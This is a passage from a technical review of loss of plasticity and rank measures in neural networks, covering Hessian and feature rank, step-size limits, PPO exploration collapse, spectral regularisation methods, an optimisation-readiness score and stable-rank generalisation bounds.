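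They estimate the rank from only 100 per-example gradients, so the estimate cannot exceed 100, although the networks have more than 200,000 parameters. The counterexample therefore shows that this estimate can miss a loss of trainability, but the exact rank might have detected it. Lewandowski and colleagues used the same kind of estimate, so their supporting evidence has a similar limitation.

*Activation Function Design Sustains Plasticity in Continual Learning* contains a possible second counterexample. Its networks learned new classes of photographs over time, and their activation functions differed in how they treated negative inputs. Accuracy was highest when the average slope for negative inputs was between about 0.6 and 0.9. As the slope approached 1, accuracy fell, but few units were inactive and the effective rank of the gradients' Gram matrix rose sharply instead of falling.

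But the rank rose sharply mainly with smooth activation functions. It stayed comparatively stable with functions that have a constant negative slope, where the peak and decline in accuracy were clearest. Accuracy on this kind of benchmark also falls when a network forgets old classes, so the result is weak evidence about the ability to learn new ones.

### Can an L2 penalty inflate the rank?

The high-rank network that stopped learning had an L2 penalty, which could in principle have inflated its rank because a penalty of strength c adds 2c to every eigenvalue of the Hessian.

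The size of this effect depends on the measure. Suppose a network has a million parameters, and its Hessian has 100 eigenvalues of 1 and the rest are 0. The Hessian's threshold rank is 99. With c = 0.001, the penalty adds 0.002 to each eigenvalue. Together these additions total 2,000, twenty times the original sum of the eigenvalues, and the threshold rank rises to about 989,500. The epsilon-rank at a cut-off of 0.03 remains 100.

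Lewandowski and colleagues avoided this problem by always measuring the Hessian rank of the loss without the penalty. The higher ranks of their regularised networks therefore come from the different weights that training reached.

Prakash and colleagues do not say whether they included the penalty, but including it would make little difference to their main result. The strongest L2 penalty they selected has c = 0.001. On Continual ImageNet, where their cut-off is 0.03, this penalty would lift only eigenvalues already between 0.028 and 0.03 over the cut-off. A shift this small could not turn a collapsed spectrum into a broad bulk.

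Baveja and colleagues do not specify this either, but they use per-example gradients, so the penalty would have a different effect. Its gradient is 2c times the weights, which is the same for every example, so adding it to 100 gradients can raise their exact rank by at most one. It could raise the threshold rank by more, but only if it cancelled a component that dominated those gradients. The penalty's curvature is therefore unlikely to explain why the rank stayed high.

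### Gradient noise and unstable curvature

Baveja and colleagues propose that a network can also stop learning because its steps are too large for the noise in its gradients or for sudden changes in curvature. Either problem can occur without a low-rank Hessian.

Suppose a step of size α follows a gradient estimated from a batch of B examples. Let g be the true gradient, s² the variance of the gradients of single examples, and λ an upper limit on the curvature along the step. To second order, the expected change in the loss is at most

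−α‖g‖² + ½αλ · α(‖g‖² + s²/B)

The first term is the progress along the true gradient, and the second is the cost of curvature, which noise makes larger. This bound guarantees an expected decrease only if

α < (2/λ) · ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + s²/B)

Without noise, the step size limit is 2/λ. If the noise term s²/B is nine times as large as ‖g‖², the limit is a tenth of that. A network can have many curvature directions and still make no progress if its gradients are weak compared with the noise. A larger batch or a smaller step would help.

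The second problem is that the largest eigenvalue may fluctuate, so a step size that was safe can become too large. Baveja and colleagues multiply this eigenvalue by the average step of Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step to the size of its recent gradients. They define volatility as the squared deviation of this product from its running average, divided by that average. If the average is 1, raising the deviation from 0.1 to 1 raises volatility from 0.01 to 1. Their limit on the step size is inversely proportional to volatility, so it would become 100 times lower.

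In networks with an L2 penalty, volatility rose before accuracy fell. Adam's steps in the first layer also grew from task to task, which made them more likely to exceed the limits. These observations are correlational, but Baveja and colleagues also intervened with a scheduler. Every 40 steps, it compared each layer's step size with a limit that combined gradient noise and volatility. It lowered the layer's learning rate by 1% if the steps were too large, and early in training it could raise the rate by 1% if they were well below the limit.

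With an L2 penalty, accuracy kept improving over the 40 tasks when the scheduler was used, but fell to chance without it. The scheduler also improved accuracy with the Wasserstein regulariser and with concatenated ReLU, an activation function that keeps the positive and negative parts of each input as separate outputs. Limits based on noise alone or volatility alone worked less consistently. With the Wasserstein regulariser, the limit based on volatility alone eventually did worse than no scheduler.

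This is good evidence that step size matters in these experiments, but weaker evidence for the exact limits. When Baveja and colleagues check for excessive noise, they compare the step size with B‖g‖²/s² and leave out the factor 2/λ, so the scheduler's limit is a rule of thumb. They also rescaled their predictions to the range of the measured accuracy, so the match shows only that predictions and accuracy rise and fall together. All the experiments used random-label MNIST with three runs per setting.

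The scheduler also kept the Hessian's estimated rank higher. Without it, the rank often collapsed, particularly with an L2 penalty. This seems to conflict with the network that stopped learning despite its high rank, but that network had a learning rate of 0.0001, while the default in the scheduler experiments was 0.001. At the higher rate, overly large steps may have lowered both accuracy and rank. Loss of curvature could then be a symptom of poor optimisation in some settings but not in others.

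### A theorem about rank collapse in PPO

In one reinforcement learning case, researchers can prove why the rank falls. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a network to choose actions by learning from its own recent attempts. For robots, the network usually outputs an average action, and the system adds random noise with standard deviation σ so that the robot tries alternatives. Training also adjusts σ, which often shrinks towards zero.

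Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the threshold rank of the Hessian collapses as this happens. For one situation and action, the Hessian of PPO's objective with respect to the network's weights is

W(G/σ² + R/σ), where G = Jᵀ(ξξᵀ − I)J

Here J describes how the average action changes with the weights, ξ is the random part of the action in units of σ, and R contains second derivatives of the average action. The factor W depends on how much better or worse the action turned out than expected.

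If an action has n components, such as the forces at n joints, J has n rows and G has rank at most n. For a batch of N situations, the G terms together have rank at most nN. As σ shrinks, 1/σ² grows faster than 1/σ, so these terms come to dominate the Hessian. Unless they cancel out completely, the threshold rank ends up at most nN. With eight joints and a batch of 100 situations, the limit is 800 directions, however many parameters the network has.

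The limit on the rank is less informative for large batches. Grieco and colleagues used batches of 24,576 situations in their experiments with a seven-jointed robot arm, which gives a limit of 172,032. This limit restricts the rank only if the network has more than 172,032 parameters.

The theorem also does not imply that the other directions become flat. Suppose a Hessian has one eigenvalue of 1/σ² and 99 eigenvalues of 0.01/σ. When σ falls from 1 to 0.01, the first grows from 1 to 10,000 and the others grow from 0.01 to 1. Lewandowski and colleagues' threshold rank drops from 99 to 1, but Prakash and colleagues' epsilon-rank, at a cut-off of 0.03, rises from 1 to 100. Learning gets harder in this example because the steepest direction limits the step size.

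In their main experiments, Grieco and colleagues tested related predictions about the gradient and the largest eigenvalue. They reset σ to its initial value every 500 rounds of training on the robot arm. As σ shrank again after each reset, the gradient grew slightly faster than 1/σ and the largest eigenvalue grew roughly as 1/σ², in line with the theory. Each reset changed σ abruptly but left the network's weights almost the same, which is evidence that σ causes the change in curvature.

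Grieco and colleagues also intervened on σ in Slippery Ant, one of the benchmarks Prakash and colleagues used. Ordinary PPO collapsed after about four million steps. Runs with an L2 penalty did not collapse, and their σ stayed higher. When they made ordinary PPO follow the σ values recorded in those runs, it performed about as well as PPO with the penalty. The benefit of L2 on this benchmark may therefore come mostly from its effect on σ, which would also give another explanation for part of L2-ER's success there.

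In another test, they let σ shrink as usual but reduced the learning rate in proportion to σ² to compensate for the growing curvature. The smaller steps prevented the collapse but did not restore the ability to adapt, and the reward stayed slightly above 2,000, compared with about 4,000 for the better methods. A robot with a small σ also tries few new actions, so it may never collect the experience it needs when the ground changes.

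## Can the rank of weights or features tell which networks will still learn?

Networks that keep learning often have high-rank features, but in some settings this relation is weak or reversed, and weight rank is no more reliable. Training methods that even out the singular values of weight matrices help networks keep learning, though much of the benefit seems to come from limiting the largest singular value. In the only direct comparison so far, a score based on the new task's gradient predicted short-term progress better than any rank did.

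### One layer, two ranks

The rank of a weight matrix depends only on the weights. Feature rank, which describes a layer's activations over a set of inputs, also depends on the inputs and the activation function. Either can be high while the other is low.

The rank of a layer's weight matrix does not determine the rank of its features. Suppose a ReLU layer has no biases and its weight matrix is the 100 by 100 identity matrix, which has rank 100. If every input is a positive multiple of one vector, the feature vectors are also all multiples of one vector, so the feature rank is at most 1. The features can also have a higher rank than the weights. A layer with a single input x and three units that compute max(0, x), max(0, x − 1) and max(0, x − 2) has a weight matrix of rank 1, but for inputs of 1, 2 and 3, its features are (1, 0, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (3, 2, 1), which have rank 3.

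Researchers sometimes confuse feature rank with weight rank. For example, *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection* (2025) reports a "feature rank" but describes it as the effective rank of the weight matrices.

### The case for feature rank

The claim that falling feature rank harms learning comes from reinforcement learning. *Implicit Under-Parameterization Inhibits Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* studied deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates the future reward of each possible action. The training targets depend partly on the network's own estimates, so the targets keep changing. The features' 99% threshold rank fell during training, and the fall was strongly associated with poor performance.

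On Atari games, the rank still collapsed when the networks learned from a fixed dataset four times as large with much broader coverage, so a shortage of data did not explain the collapse. When the networks collected their own data, taking more gradient steps made the rank collapse earlier, and performance was poor. But extra gradient steps can also make a network overfit its early data or increase its weights, so this does not show that the low rank caused the poor performance.

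*An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) also examines the effective rank of the last hidden layer in networks that learn from a fixed dataset. It treats this rank as a form of implicit regularisation, a tendency of training to favour some solutions over others. Researchers usually study such tendencies for their effect on generalisation, so low feature rank is not necessarily a defect.

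*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* looked for loss of plasticity in supervised learning, where a network's behaviour does not affect its data. It trained networks on a sequence of 2,000 Continual ImageNet tasks, with 1,200 training images per task. Test accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the last, about the level of a linear network. Networks trained with the largest of three step sizes did best on the first two tasks, but their accuracy then dropped below the linear network's. With smaller step sizes, accuracy rose at first and declined later.

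The effective rank of the hidden layers also fell in these experiments. However, any two quantities that decline over a long sequence of tasks will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

### Correlations that change sign

*Understanding plasticity in neural networks* tested whether the correlations hold across different settings. It trained 128 Q-learning networks on simple artificial games with ten states, shown as images of handwritten digits or small photographs. In some games, any action that matched the state earned a reward. In others, only the right action in the last state earned one, and the network could reach that state through a series of correct actions. Every 5,000 steps, the paper measured plasticity by training copies of each network on ten random target functions for 2,000 steps.

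The correlation between weight rank and plasticity was positive with one type of image and negative with the other. For feature rank, the sign depended on the reward structure. All the correlations were weak, and in many settings they were absent. Neither rank can therefore serve as a general indicator of plasticity. The paper also concludes that neither is a robust cause, but this is less certain because something that varies with rank, such as the size of the weights, could hide a real effect.

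*Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024) ran a similar check for generalisation, comparing feature rank after an initial phase of training with final test accuracy. Neither feature rank nor any other indicator it tried had a strong correlation with test accuracy that held across datasets and architectures.

Results for concatenated ReLU also conflict. In *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023), networks using it performed well and had high feature rank on all but one problem. In *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning with Adaptive Linearity Injection*, they had the highest rank in every setting, including those where they lost much of their plasticity. Concatenation doubles a layer's outputs for the same number of units, which raises the maximum feature rank, so comparisons with ordinary ReLU partly reflect the size of the layer.

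Interventions also have not shown that rank predicts which networks will still learn. Lewandowski and colleagues saw a tanh network lose plasticity while its feature rank stayed constant, and Prakash and colleagues found that rewarding high feature rank worked only when combined with an L2 penalty.

Gradients gave a clearer signal in one Atari game, Freeway, where some training runs learn well and others never improve. According to *Understanding plasticity in neural networks*, the gradients for different situations became less parallel in every run that learned, but stayed nearly parallel in the runs that failed. The paper leaves open whether parallel gradients cause the failure or result from it. Across 57 Atari games, the paper reports no obvious relation between the Hessian's spectrum and performance.

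### Why uneven singular values slow learning

The spectrum of the weights could plausibly affect a network's ability to learn. During training, a layer with weight matrix W receives an error signal g at its output and passes Wᵀg back to earlier layers. This multiplies the part of g along each singular direction by that direction's singular value. If the singular values are 1 and 0.01, an error along the second direction reaches the earlier layers at 1% of its strength.

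Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand (2026), in *SingularClip*, argue that this does little harm while the task stays the same, because earlier gradients built up the strong directions. A new task may need the weak directions.

In *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, Lewandowski, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2024) describe a ReLU network that has solved its first task and whose second task depends on two tiny weights, both equal to a. These weights behave exactly like the two-weight network from the first section with a target of 1. The initial gradient is proportional to a, so they estimate that learning takes on the order of 1/a steps.

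That estimate is too pessimistic because the gradient grows with the weights. At a learning rate of 0.1, each step multiplies both weights by about 1.1 while they are small. Halving the loss takes about 20 steps from a = 0.1 and about 68 from a = 0.001, so making the weights 100 times smaller adds only about 48 steps.

Kastner and colleagues prove a similar logarithmic lower bound on learning time for two-layer linear networks whose weight matrices keep a constant overall size. If the new task depends on the weakest directions, learning time grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the condition number, which is the largest singular value divided by the smallest. Uneven singular values therefore slow learning in this setting, but the bound alone does not imply a severe slowdown.

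Lewandowski and colleagues also connect the weights to the rank of a layer's per-example gradients, which is at most the layer's width times the rank of the next weight matrix. This limit rarely matters. With a width of 256 and 250 examples, even a next matrix of rank 1 gives a limit of 256, and 250 gradients can't have a rank above 250 anyway. The argument based on uneven singular values is therefore stronger than the one based on exact rank.

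### Changing the spectrum directly

Spectral regularisation, the method in *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization*, adds a penalty of (σ₁² − 1)² for each weight matrix, where σ₁ is the largest singular value. It does not penalise the other singular values because the smallest ones stayed roughly constant in the networks that Lewandowski and colleagues examined. It also penalises large biases.

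Han, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FIRE*, instead replace each weight matrix when new data arrive. The replacement is the closest matrix whose singular values all equal 1, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. To save computation, they approximate it. They divide the matrix by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, then apply a formula, usually five times, that changes each singular value σ to

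1.5σ − 0.5σ³

SingularClip periodically computes all the singular values and clips them to the range from 1/c to c. Kastner and colleagues use c = 2 for supervised learning and c = 4 for reinforcement learning.

The table shows the effect on two 100 by 100 matrices. The first is the example from the second section, with one singular value equal to 10 and the other 99 equal to 1. The second has one singular value equal to 1 and the other 99 equal to 0.01. Each cell gives the stable rank, then the effective rank.

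| Treatment | One 10, the rest 1 | One 1, the rest 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 and 88 | 1.01 and 20 |
| Spectral regularisation, if it brings σ₁ to exactly 1 | 100 and 100 | 1.01 and 20 |
| FIRE, exact | 100 and 100 | 100 and 100 |
| FIRE, five rounds | 26 and 99.6 | 1.6 and 83 |
| SingularClip with c = 2 | 26 and 99.6 | 26 and 99.6 |

Spectral regularisation leaves the second matrix unchanged because its largest singular value is already 1. Five rounds of FIRE raise the small singular values from 0.01 to only about 0.075, which raises the effective rank a lot but barely changes the stable rank.

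Small singular values need attention in some networks but not others. In Kastner and colleagues' convolutional network, which learned a series of random labellings of photographs, the condition number grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last. The first layer's largest singular value only about tripled, so most of the growth in that layer's condition number must have come from small singular values shrinking. Lewandowski and colleagues, by contrast, reported that small singular values stayed stable.

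Han and colleagues prove that a layer's output before the activation function has a high threshold rank if the layer's inputs are varied enough and its weight matrix is close enough to the ideal, meaning that the sum of (σ² − 1)² over all the singular values is below 1. After five rounds on the first matrix in the table, this sum is still about 56, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem also does not cover how the activation function changes the rank.

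### What the methods gained

All three methods helped networks keep learning, although the experiments measured different things. Lewandowski and colleagues trained ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, an image-recognition network built like a language model, on sequences of image tasks. The changes between tasks included rearranged pixels, swapped labels and new classes. Spectral regularisation was consistently among the best methods for accuracy on new images, while the other methods' results varied more with the type of change. When ResNet-18 had to memorise new random labels for each task without regularisation, its training accuracy fell as the average largest singular value rose.

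Han and colleagues tested FIRE on networks trained first on 10% of a dataset and then on all of it. FIRE did best on two of three combinations of dataset and network. On the third, which used a vision transformer, a method that shrinks weights according to the data did better. They also trained a language model of about 100 million parameters on Wikipedia text and then on a mixture that included web pages. Applying FIRE before the second phase worked better than continuing with the old weights. Restarting from random weights did not work better than continuing, because it discarded useful knowledge.

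In a comparison by Kastner and colleagues, SingularClip had the highest average training accuracy on five sequences of image tasks, with 30 runs each. The comparison included spectral regularisation but not FIRE. Accuracy was averaged over the whole task, so the score depends on how fast a network learns as well as on its final accuracy. The networks were small, and the memorisation tasks with handwritten digits and small photographs used only 2,048 images.

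In reinforcement learning, the main alternative is to reset the network to random weights periodically. On simulated robots, spectral regularisation matched resets in final performance and learned faster in five of seven environments. SingularClip outperformed resets, but when the network took only one gradient step per observation, using neither method worked better than using either. FIRE matched or beat resets on three Atari games and three humanoid robot tasks.

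### Rank or the largest singular value?

These gains alone do not show that higher rank helps. Spectral regularisation acts only on the largest singular value of each weight matrix, and lowering that value does more than raise the rank. For example, it limits how strongly a layer can amplify its input, which can keep gradient steps stable.

The size of the weights is another possible explanation. If a layer is followed by normalisation, doubling its weights leaves the network's output unchanged but halves the gradient. A gradient step with the same learning rate then changes the weights by only a quarter as much, relative to their size. Learning slows even though neither the stable rank nor the effective rank of the weights has changed.

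FIRE changes the largest singular value, the small singular values and the overall size of the weights at once, and Han and colleagues did not test these effects separately. They found that FIRE reduced the largest Hessian eigenvalue on the upcoming data more than shrinking the weights and adding noise did. Reduced curvature could therefore explain the gain as well as higher rank could.

Kastner and colleagues came closer to separating the effects by clipping one end of the spectrum at a time. Clipping only the large singular values gave strong gains over ordinary training, though smaller ones than clipping both ends. Raising only the small singular values gave about the same results as ordinary training. A large part of SingularClip's benefit therefore comes from limiting the large values. Raising the small ones seems to add something, but only when the large ones are also limited.

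They also varied how many singular values were large at the start of training on handwritten digits. They made d singular values equal and the rest tiny, then rescaled every matrix to the same sum of squared entries. Networks with a larger d needed fewer steps to fit the training images perfectly.

This is the most direct evidence that spreading out the spectrum speeds up learning, but it does not separate the effect of rank from that of the largest singular value, σ₁. At a fixed sum of squared singular values, the stable rank can rise only if σ₁ falls. For example, going from 100 equal singular values to 4 makes each five times larger.

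### Features that cannot express the labels

High rank cannot guarantee that a network will learn, because fitting the labels may require the directions that are missing. Wang and colleagues prove this using networks that have one hidden layer of ReLU units and output weights of zero.

Their regression example works for any number of inputs n from 4 upwards. For n = 4, the inputs are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), and a network with four hidden units is enough:

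1. The first hidden unit has a weight of ½ from the first input coordinate, and the second has a weight of ½ from the second. All other hidden weights are −1.
2. The first input therefore produces the features (½, 0, 0, 0), and the second produces (0, ½, 0, 0). The third and fourth inputs activate no hidden unit, so their features are all zero.
3. The labels are 0, 0, 1 and −1. Since the network outputs 0 for every input, its only errors are on the third and fourth inputs, and the loss is ¼.
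4. The gradient for the output weights adds up each input's features multiplied by its error. The first two inputs have no error and the other two have no features, so the sum is zero.
5. The gradient for the hidden weights is zero because the output weights are zero.

Gradient descent therefore leaves the network unchanged at any learning rate. The features have rank 2 out of a possible 4, and the labels lie in the two-dimensional space that the features miss. With more inputs, the features still miss only two directions. For n = 1,000, the exact rank and the effective rank are both 998, and the network still learns nothing.

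In the classification example, the features span all but one direction. For n = 4, the first two inputs belong to one class and the other two to the other. Their features are half of (1, 0, ½, ½), (0, 1, ½, ½), (½, ½, 1, 0) and (½, ½, 0, 1), which have rank 3 and an effective rank of about 2.8. The features of each class add up to the same vector, so any output weights give both classes the same total score, and the gradients from the two classes cancel.

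Wang and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide network with random hidden weights can, with high probability, remove almost all of the loss on either task in one step, so the tasks themselves are not hard.

In the classification example, almost any small change to the output weights would give the hidden weights a gradient, so the stuck network could escape. In the regression example, no small change helps, because the hidden units stay inactive for the third and fourth inputs. Counting the inputs that activate no hidden unit would reveal the regression problem, even though the rank does not.

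If the features had full rank, meaning one direction per input, neither example would work, because the output weights would have a gradient whenever there was any error. But real networks are usually trained on many more inputs than they have features. A last layer of 100 units can cover at most 100 of the 10,000 directions in which the outputs for 10,000 images could vary. Whether the network can learn quickly then depends on which directions the layer covers, as well as how many.

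### Predicting progress from the gradient

Wang and colleagues propose a score called optimisation readiness, which uses the new task's labels. Let g be the gradient on the new task, L the loss, and V the average squared distance between g and a gradient estimated from a small batch. The score is

(‖g‖² / L) × ‖g‖² / (‖g‖² + V)

The first factor measures the gradient's strength. A small step with learning rate η lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², so the fraction of the loss it removes is about η times this factor. The second factor measures the gradient's reliability and is the same ratio by which noise lowers Baveja and colleagues' limit on the step size.

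The score differs between the two settings of the two-weight network that both output zero when the target is 1. At w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, ‖g‖² is 1 and the loss is 0.5, so the score is 2. A step of size 0.1 should therefore remove about 20% of the loss, and it actually removes 19%. When both weights are zero, the gradient and the score are also zero, so the network does not learn.

They also prove a lower bound on how much one step reduces the loss when the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance in parameter space. If the learning rate is αR/β, where R is the reliability factor and α is between 0 and 1, the step removes on average a fraction of the loss equal to at least α(1 − α)/β times the score.

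To compare the score with rank measures, Wang and colleagues saved networks at regular intervals during training on two sequences of tasks, permuted MNIST and Slowly-Changing Regression. The inputs in Slowly-Changing Regression are strings of bits, some of which change gradually over the sequence. The researchers then measured how much of the loss on separate validation tasks each saved network removed in 1, 10 and 100 steps. The table shows how often each measure correctly picked the more trainable of two saved networks, with ranges covering the three numbers of steps.

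| Measure | Slowly-Changing Regression | Permuted MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation readiness | 98–99% | 90–91% |
| Gram matrix threshold rank | 77–78% | Not measured |
| Hessian threshold rank | 73–75% | 72–82% |
| Feature effective rank | 70% | 86–87% |
| Feature threshold rank | 69% | 83–84% |
| Share of active units | 67–68% | 35–39% |

All the rank measures did better than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. Hessian rank did slightly better than feature rank on the regression tasks but worse on permuted MNIST, where its accuracy fell from 82% for one step to 72% for 100. The share of active units did worse than guessing on permuted MNIST, so networks with more active units tended to be less trainable there.

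The comparison is somewhat unfair to the threshold ranks because they are whole numbers and the test counts a tie as a mistake. In the regression network, the last hidden layer has only five units, so its threshold rank can be at most 5 and ties must be common.

Wang and colleagues also measure Hessian rank differently from Lewandowski and colleagues' curvature experiments. They apply the 99% threshold to squared singular values. For permuted MNIST, they estimate the Hessian from only 128 per-example gradients. Their result is therefore weak evidence against other versions of Hessian rank.

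The high accuracy of optimisation readiness for a single step is expected, because its first factor almost gives the progress of one small step. The results for 100 steps are more informative, but those steps were also small, with a learning rate of 0.001. Each batch had four examples, so each network saw at most 400. Progress over a full task could depend on changes in the features that the initial gradient does not reveal.

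The test was also small. The regression networks had two hidden layers of 5 units each, and the image networks had three hidden layers of 100 units each. Wang and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or large models.

In the regression tasks, the score was still the most accurate measure when estimated from only ten examples. On permuted MNIST, when estimated from 100 or 1,000 images, it could be less accurate than feature rank computed on all 10,000, but it was still more accurate than feature rank computed on the same number of images.

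## Do weight matrices of lower rank go with better generalisation?

Networks whose weight matrices have lower rank often have a smaller generalisation gap, and several theorems give upper bounds on the gap that depend on a measure of rank. But these bounds are too loose to be informative for networks of practical size, and in a comparison of thousands of networks, one of them tended to be larger for networks with smaller gaps. The training settings that lower rank also change other properties of the weights, so low rank may accompany good generalisation without causing it.

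### A bound that contains the stable rank

A generalisation bound guarantees, with high probability, that a network's error on new data is at most its error on the training data plus a stated amount. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved one for ReLU classifiers. They count a training example as correct only if the score of the right class beats every other score by more than a margin γ. Suppose the network has d layers with at most h units each, the inputs have length at most B, and there are m training examples. Apart from a smaller logarithmic term, the error on new data then exceeds this stricter training error by at most a constant times

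√(B² d² h log(dh) · P · S / (γ² m))

Here P is the product of the squared largest singular values of all the weight matrices, and S is the sum of their stable ranks. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) interprets P as the network's sensitivity to changes in its input.

The proof works out how much random noise the weights can absorb before the predictions change:

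1. Rescale the layers so that they all have the same largest singular value, β. In a ReLU network, this need not change the output.
2. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. If the noise is small compared with the weights, the output changes by at most about eBβ^(d−1) times the sum of the noise matrices' largest singular values.
3. Choose σ small enough that, at least half the time, no score changes by more than γ/4. An example with a margin above γ then stays correct.
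4. Apply the PAC-Bayes theorem, which limits the error of the noisy network by its training error plus a penalty. The penalty grows with the distance between the noisy weights and a distribution fixed before training. If that distribution is the same noise centred on zero, the distance is the sum of the squared weights divided by 2σ².

The tolerable σ is inversely proportional to β^(d−1), so the distance is proportional to β^(2d−2) times the sum of the squared weights. This equals P × S, where P is β^(2d) and S is the sum of the squared weights divided by β². The stable rank therefore enters the proof as the total size of the weights relative to their strongest direction, not as a count of directions.

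### How much the stable rank changes the bound

If each of ten layers has a largest singular value of 2, P is 4¹⁰, or about a million, and the bound is 1,024 times as large as it would be with P = 1. Halving every stable rank reduces the bound by a factor of only about 1.4. Lowering each largest singular value from 2 to 1.93 would have about the same effect if the margin and the stable ranks stayed fixed.

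The margin usually changes with the weights. Halving all the weights in this network divides P by about a million, but it also divides every score and margin by 1,024, so the ratio P/γ² and the bound stay the same. The bound depends on how large the margins are compared with the largest scores that the singular values allow.

In the most favourable case that Neyshabur and colleagues consider, B²P/γ² is about 1. In that case, consider a network with ten layers of 100 units, or roughly 100,000 weights, where each weight matrix has a stable rank of 10. With the constants from the proof, the bound on its error rate falls below 100% only with more than 100 billion training examples.

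Even a loose bound might improve on one that counts parameters. In the same favourable case, Neyshabur and colleagues find that their bound does so if the stable ranks are well below h/d, which is 10 in this example. They consider this condition fairly mild, but meeting it requires some structure in the weights, since a large square matrix of independent random numbers has a stable rank of about a quarter of its width. They also acknowledge that a revised bound by Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky is always at least as good as theirs, and that numerically computed bounds for a particular network are much tighter.

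### Newer bounds for approximately low rank

*Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (Ledent, Alves and Lei, 2025) replaces the stable rank with a measure equal to the p-stable rank from the second section. Each layer can have its own p between 0 and 2, chosen after training to minimise the bound.

At p = 0, the bound uses the exact rank, and the product of the layers' largest singular values drops out. For a network of fixed width, the number of examples needed then grows with width × rank × depth², compared with width² × depth² for a bound that counts all parameters. Raising p gives less weight to small singular values but makes the bound depend on the product again.

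The table shows this trade-off for ten 100-by-100 layers. Each has one large singular value and 99 others, each a hundredth as large. The inputs have length at most 1, and the loss changes no faster than the scores. The last two columns give the number of training examples at which the bound drops to 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| p | p-stable rank of each layer | Examples if the largest singular value is 1 | Examples if it is 2 |
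|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 million | 2.0 million |
| 0.5 | 10.9 | 1.0 million | 16 million |
| 1 | 1.99 | 0.9 million | 87 million |
| 2 | 1.01 | 2.8 million | 2.9 billion |

A similar estimate based on counting the 100,000 parameters gives about a million examples. Approximate low rank therefore helps slightly when the largest singular values are 1. When they are 2, the best choice is p = 0, and the exact rank doesn't help because it is 100 in every layer.

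Ledent and colleagues tested their bounds on small networks trained on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 photographs. As the layers got wider, the new bounds grew more slowly than earlier bounds. On the digits, this matched the generalisation gap better, since the gap stayed about the same. But in the digit experiments they encouraged low rank by adding extra linear layers and using the strongest weight decay that still allowed 90% accuracy. They also left out constants and logarithmic factors, and they state that the bounds are vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation.

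Other recent bounds have the same problem. A 2025 bound by Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio also uses the rank of the layers, but it contains a constant raised to the power of the depth. Ledent and colleagues estimate that this constant is at least 11, which gives a factor of about 26 billion or more for ten layers. Pinto and colleagues suspect that a better proof could remove this factor.

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024), in *Towards Better Generalization*, prove a bound for networks with one hidden layer whose weight matrix has a very low rank. The bound depends on the number of inputs plus the number of hidden units, whereas a general bound depends on the product of the two. For their experiment with 784 inputs, 32,768 hidden units and 9,000 training images, this lowers the bound from about 520 to about 19, ignoring constants, but it would have to be below 1 to be informative.

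Ledent and colleagues mention some informative generalisation bounds. One, by Biggs and Guedj, applies to two-layer networks and depends on the size of the weights. Researchers obtained others by compressing a network or optimising the bound itself. These bounds can certify that a particular network generalises, but they do not show that low stable rank is the reason.

### Can the bounds at least rank networks?

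A bound that is far too large could still be larger for networks that generalise worse. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, tested whether more than 40 measures follow this pattern. They trained 2,187 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, one for every combination of three values of seven settings: batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width. Repeats and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They stopped training at the same low loss each time so that differences in how well the networks fit the training data would not explain the results.

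They scored each measure by comparing networks in pairs. A pair counts as +1 if the network with the higher value has the larger generalisation gap and −1 if it has the smaller one, and the score is the average over pairs. They calculated a second score by comparing only networks that differ in a single setting, then averaging over the seven settings.

| Measure | All pairs | One setting at a time |
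|---|---|---|
| Spectral bound | −0.54 | −0.43 |
| Distance of the weights from their initial values | −0.26 | −0.34 |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | −0.15 |
| Size of the weights | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| True gap with a little random noise added | 0.71 | 0.49 |

The spectral bound, which resembles the one by Neyshabur and colleagues, put about 77% of the pairs in the wrong order. Its score was negative for all seven settings. The version in the table uses the weights themselves, as a sum of stable ranks does. A version that used the weights' distance from their initial values scored even lower. Jiang and colleagues also tried the bound's terms separately, but this did not improve the results. Measures of how much the loss rises when the weights are perturbed did best overall.

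The bound failed most clearly when only the depth changed, with a score of −0.91. Each extra layer adds a factor to P, but the deeper networks in this experiment had smaller gaps. P can easily outweigh the stable ranks, so the bound's failure is only weak evidence against the stable rank itself.

Later work suggests that a measure with a good average score can still fail badly under some conditions. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) tests 24 measures derived from the earlier comparison and reports how each one performs under its worst conditions.

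Each of the 24 measures always predicted the wrong direction of change under at least one set of conditions. No measure was reliable across both CIFAR-10 and a dataset of photographed house numbers, although some were fairly reliable in 90% of the conditions on the house numbers alone. *Position* (2025) likewise argues that many generalisation measures are fragile. One measure it tests is the ratio of a matrix's Frobenius norm to its largest singular value, which equals the square root of the stable rank.

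### Why training lowers the rank

Most explanations of why trained weight matrices have low rank rely mainly on weight decay, the L2 penalty from earlier sections. *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization* (Galanti, Gupte and colleagues, 2022) starts from the gradient. For a fully connected layer, the gradient from a single example is the product of a column vector and a row vector, so its rank is at most 1. The gradient from a batch of B examples has rank at most B.

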